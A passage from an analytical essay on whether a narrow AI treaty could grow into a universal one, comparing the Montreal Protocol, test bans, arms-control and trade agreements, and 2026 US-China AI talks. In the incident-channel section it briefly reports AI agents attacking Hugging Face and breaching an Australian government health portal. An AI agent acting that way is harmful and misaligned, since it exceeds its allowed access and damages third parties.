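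An AI treaty could copy this entry rule, but the result would depend on what the rule counted. The United States and China would easily pass a two-thirds test based on where AI computing is located, but they would need Taiwan's participation to pass one based on where the leading chips are made.

Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from these countries within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and a 1990 revision also banned exports to them. Parties also had to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the purpose was to keep factories from moving to countries that had not signed. The OECD calls this use of trade restrictions novel.

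Staying out became more expensive as others joined. Suppose a country exported refrigerators worth $100 million a year, spread evenly over its customers. It stood to lose about $33 million in sales once a third of those customers had joined, and $90 million once 90 percent had. It could also lose its supply of CFCs, unless it made them itself or bought them from the few countries still outside.

A non-party could escape the restrictions if its data showed it complied with the controls. An AI treaty could offer the same exemption to states that let inspectors confirm they were staying within the ceiling. The draft by Scher and colleagues reserves AI chips for members, except for a special arrangement it suggests for Taiwan.

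Developing countries with low CFC use could also delay the controls by ten years. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main gases by 2000 and created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. The International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* adds that these countries benefited from the transfer of cleaner technology. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and donors would add $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also held half the seats on the committee that ran the fund, so joining gave them some control over its spending.

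The WTO dates universal ratification to 2009, and the protocol now has 198 parties. It is hard to tell how much the threat of trade restrictions contributed, because funding and better substitutes for CFCs arrived within the same few years. The threat probably mattered most to countries that exported products containing CFCs, while the funding probably mattered most to countries that could not otherwise afford to change.

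### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus asked in 2015 whether a trade penalty could do the same for climate change. He proposed a club whose members would charge at least an agreed price for emitting carbon dioxide and put a tariff of a few percent on all imports from countries outside the club. He preferred this to a tariff based on the carbon in each product because it would be simpler and put more pressure on outsiders.

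Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and calculated what each would pay to cut emissions, what it would gain from a cooler climate, and how tariffs would affect its trade. He then looked for clubs that were stable in the same sense as Barrett's treaties. He tested carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club cut emissions noticeably more than its members would have separately. At the lower carbon prices, a small tariff brought nearly every region in. At $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff could not sustain a large club.

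Suppose joining the club would cost a country $4 billion a year in emission cuts and bring it $1 billion in climate benefits from those cuts, a net cost of $3 billion. If it exports $100 billion a year to club members and the tariff costs it 2 percent of that, staying out costs $2 billion, so it does better to stay out. If the club grows until the country exports $200 billion a year to members, staying out costs $4 billion and it does better to join.

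Nordhaus's results suggest that the stricter an AI treaty is, the fewer states a given penalty can attract. A ceiling that stopped only the largest training runs would be like a low carbon price, while a halt that also ended research and confined chips to monitored sites would be closer to the $100 price.

A tariff raises revenue and can lower the price that members pay for imports, so in Nordhaus's model the members often gain by imposing it. A chip embargo reduces their own companies' sales. Each member would be tempted to let its companies sell a few chips to outsiders, and more so as scarcity outside the treaty pushed up the price. General tariffs on outsiders' goods might therefore be easier to keep up than the embargo, though they would do less to limit the AI models outsiders could train.

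### Why AI is a harder case than CFCs

CFCs were unusually easy to give up. Chemical companies found substitutes for most uses, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that year that the protocol's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion in the long run. If the United States had made the cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, mainly from fewer cases of skin cancer. In Schelling's terms, *k* was 1, because a single country could benefit from cutting CFCs alone. By contrast, Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused AI development alone, it would gain only about six months.

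A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol and kept making CFCs gained little, because the export market was disappearing and CFCs could not be used to dominate other countries. But a state that continued frontier AI development while its rivals stopped might gain a large military or economic advantage. Existing models and specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, could replace some of what a country would give up by joining an AI treaty, but not that advantage.

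The founders of the Montreal Protocol also had more time. China and India took four or five years to join, and the damage they could do to the ozone layer in the meantime was limited and mostly reversible. Scher and colleagues expect the founders of an AI treaty to have only a couple of years. If they are right, a treaty that gained members as quickly as the Montreal Protocol did would be too slow.

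These differences matter much less for the many countries that have no prospect of building superintelligence. They would be giving up something they weren't going to do, so access to chips, models and a modest fund might be enough to persuade them to join. The handful of states with the money, chips and talent to continue developing it would be harder to persuade.

One of them would be the government in the earlier example that put the chance of losing control at 10 percent, and so expected 40 from going ahead and 13 from universal restraint. To change its mind, trade penalties would have to reduce the value of going ahead by more than 27, over a quarter of the 100 it assigned to building superintelligence first. If it raised its estimate of the chance to 15 percent, going ahead would be worth only 10, and it would prefer restraint without any penalty. For such a state, credible evidence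 about the danger could be as effective as a very large sanction, so the members might do well to share the results of their own safety tests.

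## Have narrow treaties grown into universal ones before?

The Montreal Protocol gained nearly every state as a member, tightened its rules and ended almost all production of CFCs. Elsewhere, these three changes have not always happened together. Some treaties gained members while their rules stayed weak, and some states changed their behaviour without joining.

### The partial test ban

By the summer of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out about 450 nuclear tests above ground, and parents were reading about radioactive strontium in milk. The three governments had been discussing a ban on all tests since 1958, but they disagreed about inspections. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more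 than three.

In July 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union gave up on banning underground nuclear tests. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that they then needed only 12 days to finish the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could generally detect from outside the other's borders.

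Any state could join the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and about 125 have. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the signatories, all countries that might have built nuclear weapons. But the treaty didn't forbid anyone to build a bomb, and India exploded its first nuclear device underground in 1974 without breaking it.

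France and China refused to join. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, China was about to test its own, and a ban would have made it harder for both to catch up. Together they carried out more than 60 atmospheric tests after 1963. France stopped in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it in the International Court of Justice and it had learned to test underground. China's last atmospheric test was in 1980. Neither country signed, but Atomic Archive notes that both now follow the rule.

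Atmospheric testing therefore continued for 17 years after the treaty. The harm from fallout grew with the number of tests, so the founders' restraint was useful even while France and China kept testing. A treaty against superintelligence might not have that advantage, since a single project in one outside state could cause a catastrophe.

The treaty did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union conducted about two thirds of their nuclear tests after it took effect, all underground.

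### Thirty-three years to a full ban

The founders of the 1963 treaty promised in its preamble to keep seeking an end to all nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. From 1977 to 1980 they negotiated with Britain on a full ban but did not reach agreement.

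A group of non-nuclear members then tried to extend the ban to underground tests by amending the treaty. The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (Centre for International Law, 1963) allows any party to propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can require a conference to consider it. The group gathered enough support, and the conference met in January 1991. But an amendment also needed the consent of all three founders. The United States and Britain opposed it, so the conference left the treaty unchanged.

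The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty came five years later from a different forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that it takes effect only after ratification by all 44 named states, which are those in the conference with nuclear power or research reactors. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the treaty has 179 parties, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

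If the negotiators had required only two thirds of the 44 to ratify, the treaty would be in force, since 35 have done so. But it would still not bind the three countries with the largest arsenals. A looser rule for entry into force can keep a few states from holding up everyone else without making those states join.

Nuclear testing has nevertheless almost stopped. The head of the treaty's organisation, Robert Floyd, counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, a fall from around 40 a year to less than one every two years. The treaty can't have caused all of this decline, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had each carried out their last test by 1992, before negotiations on it began. The restraint is also fragile. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia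 and China of having already done so, which both deny.

It's harder to say whether the partial ban helped bring about the full one or made it less urgent. There is a fairly strong case that it hindered the full ban. The public had feared fallout, and once tests moved underground, the protests faded. The American military chiefs supported the 1963 treaty on the condition that underground testing continue vigorously, so the deal behind the partial ban also strengthened the programme that a full ban would have had to end.

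However, a full ban was not achievable in 1963 because governments disagreed over inspections, and several more years of protest might not have settled the dispute. The end of the Cold War and better seismic monitoring probably did more to make a full ban possible than the 1963 treaty did. The partial ban therefore doesn't seem to have led to the full one, or to have caused most of the delay in reaching it.

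### Nearly every state, and no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, has come much closer to universal membership. Britain proposed a ban in the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1971, and states began signing the convention in April 1972. Nearly 190 states are now parties.

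The Biological Weapons Convention included no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. The United States had already decided on its own in 1969 to give up its biological weapons, so the convention confirmed that choice. The Soviet Union signed and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

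Members spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The talks required consensus, so this refusal ended them.

The same weakness helps explain why so many states joined. Governments without biological weapons gave up nothing by signing, and those that had them could keep them secretly. An AI treaty that postponed inspections could also grow quickly, but its size would be little evidence of compliance. The founders would find it easier to require inspections at the start, when only two or three governments have to accept them, than to add them once every member can object.

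### Nuclear limits that stayed between two states

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in the INF Treaty of 1987. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors. Later treaties limited long-range weapons. START I (signed in 1991) allowed each side 6,000 warheads, and New START (2010) allowed 1,550 deployed warheads, although the two treaties counted warheads differently.

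ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* (2026) quotes the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's view that diplomacy between Washington and Moscow helped reduce the world's nuclear arsenal by more than 80 percent from its Cold War peak. Treaties account for only part of that reduction, because both governments also scrapped thousands of short-range weapons in 1991 without a treaty.

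START I's membership hardly grew. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became parties after the Soviet Union broke up, but only because they had inherited Soviet weapons, which they then gave up. No other nuclear state joined.

The United States and Russia tried to widen the INF Treaty in October 2007, when they jointly invited all countries to give up the missiles it banned. None of the countries that mattered accepted. China would have had to destroy most of its land-based missiles, and the United States and Russia had nothing to offer in return, because they had destroyed theirs sixteen years earlier. The United States left the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that the treaty stopped the United States from building missiles that China was allowed to build.

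New START lasted only a little longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American compliance report for 2024, which found that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". The United States couldn't be sure because inspections had stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. Liang's (2026) *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States said it wanted a modernised treaty instead, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for one that includes China.

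The United States and Russia hold roughly 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, according to RFE/RL, so a treaty between them covers about the same share of warheads as an American-Chinese treaty would cover of the world's AI compute. The remaining tenth was still enough to stall the process. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* explains that China has long refused to negotiate limits because its arsenal is much smaller and it thinks the other two have a special responsibility to cut first. Britain and France have been reluctant for a similar reason. The United States, meanwhile, hesitates to accept new limits that leave out China's growing force.

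Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps toward limits. Earlier that day, Trump said that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks him to cut 2,000 American ones. In a small change, Xi's own statement left out the usual demand that America and Russia make deep cuts first. Daryl Kimball's editorial for the Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without results.

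The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with smaller measures, such as an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has separate agreements like this with the other two. A more ambitious idea is for all three to stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach even if it loads every launcher it has. An equal limit avoids the argument over who should cut more. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, discussed earlier, has the same advantage because its training limit is the same for everyone. But a country far below a limit can accept it and keep building, so the limit has to be low enough to restrain newcomers as well.

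### What trade agreements did to outsiders

Trade provides many more cases than nuclear weapons, which provide only a handful. More than 250 regional trade agreements were in force by 2008, and governments record a tariff for every product. Economists have used these records to study Bhagwati's question of whether small trade deals are building blocks or stumbling blocks on the way to global free trade.

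They look at the tariff a country charges countries with which it has no special deal, which trade lawyers call the most-favoured-nation (MFN) tariff. If small agreements are building blocks, this tariff should fall after a country lowers tariffs for its partners in an agreement. If they are stumbling blocks, it should rise, or fall more slowly than it would have otherwise.

Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, studied the United States in the Uruguay Round, the worldwide trade negotiations that ended in 1994. He compared American tariffs on each product before and after the round, in an equation of this form:

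*Δtᵢ = γ + γ_I + βPᵢ + ηXᵢ + uᵢ*

Here *Δtᵢ* is the change in the MFN tariff on product *i*. *Pᵢ* is 1 if at least one country could already export that product to the United States at a reduced tariff, and 0 if none could. The two γ terms capture how far the United States cut tariffs in general and in that industry, *Xᵢ* covers influences such as bargaining power, and *uᵢ* is what the equation doesn't explain. Most tariffs fell, so the positive β that Limão found means that they fell less on products with a special deal.

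His explanation is that rich countries often offer low tariffs in exchange for cooperation on other matters, such as drug control or labour standards. Once every country gets the low tariff, it no longer gives any of them a reason to cooperate. *The Clash of Liberalizations* (Karacaovali and Limão, 2008) found the same pattern in the European Union, which cut tariffs almost twice as much on products without preferences as on products with them. It estimates that the preferences kept tariffs about 1.4 percentage points higher, on products whose average tariff was 4.7 percent. *The Impact of Trade Preferences on Multilateral Tariff Cuts* (Ketterer, Bernhofen and Milner) reports a similar effect from Japan's preferences for developing countries.

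Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?*, reached the opposite result for Latin America. Their data cover ten countries and 100 industries from 1990 to 2001, and they measured the size of each preference instead of only whether one existed. In simplified form, their main equation is:

*ΔMFN = γ + β₁ΔPREF + β₂(ΔPREF × CU) + u*

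*ΔPREF* is the previous year's change in the lowest tariff a country charged to any partner. *CU* is 1 if the agreement is a customs union, whose members charge a common tariff to outsiders, and 0 if it is a free trade area, whose members each set their own. The γ term removes changes that affected all of a country's industries in a given year. A positive β₁ means that tariffs for partners and outsiders fall together, which supports the view that trade agreements are building blocks.

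One study found that when a country had a 15 percent tariff on imports from everywhere and then let one partner sell duty-free, it tended to lower its tariff on other countries by more than three percentage points. The study found no clear effect in customs unions.

Some industries might be easier to open to everyone. Estevadeordal and colleagues tested for this by using the tariff cuts of a country's partners to predict the country's own cuts, and if anything the result became stronger. They also argue that a general shift toward free trade would have lowered tariffs in customs unions as much as in free trade areas.

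An example can explain the Latin American result. Suppose an outsider sells a machine for $100 and the tariff brings it to $115, while a partner sells the same machine duty-free for $110. Buyers choose the partner's machine. The country pays $10 more for each machine than the outsider charges, and its government collects no tariff. If it lowers the tariff on outsiders to 9 percent, the outsider's machine costs $109 and buyers switch back. With a typical American tariff of, say, 3 percent, a partner could win customers only by charging less than $103, so the United States would lose at most $3 a machine and have little reason to lower its tariff on outsiders.

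Estevadeordal and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the difference. Latin American countries were lowering tariffs on their own initiative, whereas the American and European studies looked at cuts negotiated worldwide. Latin American countries also gave preferences mostly in return for trade concessions. The purpose of the preferences may matter most. In the Uruguay Round, Canada, also a rich country, appears to have cut its tariffs more on goods covered by its trade agreement with the United States, and that agreement was mainly about trade.

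An AI treaty could have the problem Limão identified if its founders rewarded members with something that loses value when others get it, because countries that already had it would have a reason to keep the group small. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives members access to AI chips but lets the council cap world chip production. Under a tight cap, each new member would compete with existing members for the same supply. Forethought's draft divides a fixed pool of equity among countries in good standing, so each newcomer would reduce the others' shares.

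Karacaovali and Limão found no stumbling-block effect when a partner became a full member of the EU. This fits their model, because the EU could pay a full member directly instead of rewarding it with a privileged tariff. Founders of an AI treaty could similarly avoid the effect by offering newcomers money or access to existing models, which many countries can use at once.

### What made the difference

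The arms control and environmental cases differ most in what newcomers had to give up and in who could tighten the rules.

| Treaty | Did membership grow? | Did the rules become stricter? | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, to every state | Yes, from 1990 onward | Yes, nearly everywhere |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes, but without France and China | No; the full ban is a separate treaty | Members moved their tests underground |
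| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, to nearly every state | Hardly; no inspections | The Soviet Union expanded its programme |
| INF Treaty to New START | Only through the Soviet breakup | Yes, until the limits lapsed | Large American and Russian cuts |

States joined readily when they had to give up little. Most new members of the test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention did not have the weapons concerned. The states that refused were building up their arsenals and expected to gain by continuing, as France and China did in 1963 and as China did again with nuclear limits. If AI follows the same pattern, more than a hundred countries could join a treaty within a few years while the two or three most able to build superintelligence stayed out. The Montreal Protocol overcame this problem with money, trade restrictions and, above all, good substitutes, and China and India joined while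 they still had little CFC industry to lose.

How easily a treaty could be tightened depended on who could block changes. Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up existing cuts by a qualified majority vote, and the decision binds everyone. By contrast, any founder could veto a change to the test ban, and any member could stop the talks on biological weapons inspections. The American-Chinese council in the draft by Scher and colleagues could tighten the rules without anyone else's consent. That is fast when the two countries agree, but either could block later reforms, as the United States and Britain did in 1991 when other countries tried to extend the test ban.

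None of the weapons treaties developed nearly as fast as an AI treaty would need to. It took 33 years to get from a partial test ban to a full ban on paper, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after more than half a century.

These cases are also a poor sample, because writers tend to remember treaties that succeeded or failed spectacularly. Suppose 10 of 100 narrow treaties became universal, and historians remembered 8 of those 10 and 8 of the other 90. Half of the remembered treaties would have become universal, although the true rate was one in ten. People proposing a new treaty add to the bias by choosing encouraging precedents. The preamble of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website refers to earlier arms control agreements, and the draft's notes describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined. The notes could equally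 have described a less encouraging precedent, the INF Treaty, which ended with no new nuclear power bound by it.

The bias can also run the other way. Governments often settle for a narrow treaty because they have already failed to get a broad one, as the test ban negotiators did in 1963. Such treaties deal with unusually difficult problems, so they might have ended up narrow, or never been agreed, whether their founders had started narrow or broad.

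## Are today's AI agreements growing toward a universal one?

None of the AI agreements in place by December 2026 limits frontier training. They might still be first steps, because governments that get used to exchanging information about AI could later find limits easier to accept. Much depends on the United States and China, which have begun to talk about AI but have put very little in writing.

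### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. Singer (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips.

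That November, President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House published the commitment and China's official summary echoed it. It was a political statement with no means of checking compliance, and it probably didn't require either side to change its plans. But both governments put the same promise on record, which they have not always managed to do since.

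Under Trump, the two countries agreed to resume talks on AI. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The first session took place in September, during trade talks in New York and Washington. *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent set up the dialogue under their existing mechanism for trade consultations. This is convenient because the two men meet often, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

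Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue when Xi visited Washington later that month. Their governments then published separate accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two accounts describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and says the next exchange will happen by November, while the Chinese government calls it "AI" and says the exchange will happen in November. The Chinese list of eight outcomes, reproduced in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), places AI between drug enforcement and two pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

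Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as replying only that it "respects the US side's wording". The ambiguity hardly matters in a dialogue, but it would in a treaty. A ban on "superintelligence" would cover only systems that don't exist yet under the word's older meaning, but every chatbot under the new American one.

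Neither text obliges anyone to report anything, and neither gives a third country a way to take part.

### How the incident channel could work

It is not clear that the channel is operating. Bessent spoke about it on 10 November, more than six weeks after the announcement, but he did not say in his prepared remarks whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it.

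Specialists who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested which AI incidents one government might report to the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would set the threshold at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

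The domestic step could take too long in a crisis. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had shut down a hospital in Shanghai instead, Washington might have had nothing to report for a week, and Chinese investigators could have traced the attack to American servers in the meantime.

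The threshold for reporting is also hard to set. Every report reveals something to a rival about what a country's models can do or how badly its companies guard them, so both governments have reason to set the threshold high. But if the channel carried only one message a year, officials would get little practice using it. The other government also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

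Even so, a working channel would help a later treaty. Baker and colleagues suggested judging a breach partly by whether the host government reports it promptly, which requires somewhere to send the report. Other countries could copy the reporting format, and some already have incidents to report. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data, but Australia is not part of the American-Chinese channel.

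### The Shenzhen meeting

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the United States and China to use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

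Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. In a speech at the summit, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports.

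A day later, the American side announced two agreements. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes his summary that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a significant change for a president who had opposed regulation, but notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

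China's account of the meeting, published in Global Times (2026) and based on a report by the state news agency Xinhua, includes Xi's appeal for coordination and human control but no agreement on military AI or joint guardrails. Leaders can bind their states orally if they intend to create a legal obligation, but neither government has described the conversation as creating one. For now, the only evidence of the military commitment seems to be Bessent's account.

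The commitment is wider than the one Biden obtained because it covers all major operations, not only nuclear ones. It is also vague. An officer who spends ten seconds approving an AI-generated list of targets counts as "involved", and a state could still automate any operation it considered minor. The commitment does not affect which AI systems either country may train.

Trump's two positions may be more consistent than they sound, because he could object to rules that an international body writes and still accept rules that he and Xi write themselves. This would support the first premise of the stepping-stone argument, that a few states can agree sooner than all states can. It would weaken the third, since a president who rejects "globalist" regulation may not want to open his agreement with Xi to all other states.

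China and the United States have confirmed 27 November for the next session of their AI dialogue, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). The two presidents' next chance to settle anything themselves is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The summit's main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies (Realitatea, *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația*, 2026), so limits on AI would be an odd fit.

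### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that does restrain frontier AI, though only in China. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the rule increases scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. Before the rule, Chinese developers that could not buy the best chips might rent them from a data centre in a third country. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule.

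A treaty would also have to deal with rented chips. Cloud companies can obey the rule only if they know who their customers are, and treaty inspectors would want the same records. But the rule doesn't place a similar limit on American developers, so Beijing has reason to see it as an attempt to hold China back. It may suspect the same motive behind American proposals on safety.

The rule may also lose force as China makes more of its own chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is still the H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few because China is building up its own production. He also thinks China is many years behind. If that gap narrows, access to American chips will be a weaker reward for joining a treaty, and records kept outside China will cover less of the world's supply.

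Trump said after the trip that he would penalise American companies for building data centres abroad. If he did, more of the world's compute would end up in the United States, and a treaty between the two powers would cover more of it. Countries that had hoped to host those data centres would have less compute to bargain with.

Bessent leads the dialogue with China, and his department helped write the chip rule, so he is well placed to offer a trade. Singer argues that the United States should refuse any deal that exchanges chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024. That would protect the American lead but rule out what the Chinese delegation sought in Geneva. The talks would then be limited to subjects where both sides benefit without needing concessions in return, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Singer thinks this is enough to start with, partly because Chinese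 laboratories now test for extreme risks themselves.

### How much further the talks could go

These exchanges can be seen as confidence-building, small practical steps that make rivals less likely to misjudge each other. The September summit brought no breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the working groups it created because they could keep disputes from escalating. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments should get into the habit of talking before they need to. Sisson expects that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. In a commentary quoted in Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026), Chan argues that the two countries can reduce shared risks without broad trust or strategic alignment. Singer expects other countries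 to benefit too, because only the United States and China can build the foundation that a global conversation about these risks needs.

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the US and China may already be cooperating almost as much as they can. He argues that the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep racing. He accepts that the talks could build confidence but doubts that they will lead to anything more.

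Military talks between the two countries support that doubt. Their armed forces have met under a maritime safety agreement since 1998. In November 2026 they met in Shanghai to review how their ships and aircraft should behave when they encounter each other (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). The talks may well have prevented collisions, but in 28 years they have not limited how many ships either navy builds, and they were never meant to. They show that useful talks can continue for decades without leading to arms control.

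The evidence on AI is mixed. Since 2024, the subjects have widened from nuclear launch decisions to accidents, testing and military operations in general. The commitments have not become firmer, and the latest one appears in only one government's account. But Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and two months later he was promising guardrails. That shift suggests McGuire's ceiling may not be fixed, and a serious accident could raise it. A guardrail that both governments published in the same words would be the first good evidence that it had risen.

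### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded an organisation that other states can join, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

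Twelve of the 29 countries that signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization are Asian and ten are African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain or any member of the EU. The original group has one country at the frontier of AI and lacks Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, the three economies on which the supply of leading chips depends.

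*China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post relaying a Chinese foreign ministry briefing, reports that China has ratified the agreement and that the organisation now has 38 founding members, nine more than about four months earlier. At that rate nearly every country would belong within six years, whereas the Montreal Protocol needed more than twenty. But the rate is weak evidence about whether the states that matter most will join, because membership seems to require almost nothing of them. The ministry said that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building capacity in poorer countries. It also described China as taking the lead in ratifying, which suggests that few other members had ratified by November and that the organisation had not yet started work.

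The organisation's published aims include no restrictions on training AI models. If it succeeds, more countries will be able to build and use AI, which they reasonably want but which expands AI development rather than limiting it. The organisation could still matter to a later treaty, because the conditional treaty and the US-China draft both need a way to reward states that hold back. An organisation that already delivers training, models and computing to poorer countries could distribute those rewards.

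### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention requires more of its members than the Shanghai agreement appears to. Only the EU has ratified the convention, but its reach is a little wider than a single ratification suggests, because an agreement that the EU concludes also binds its 27 member states.

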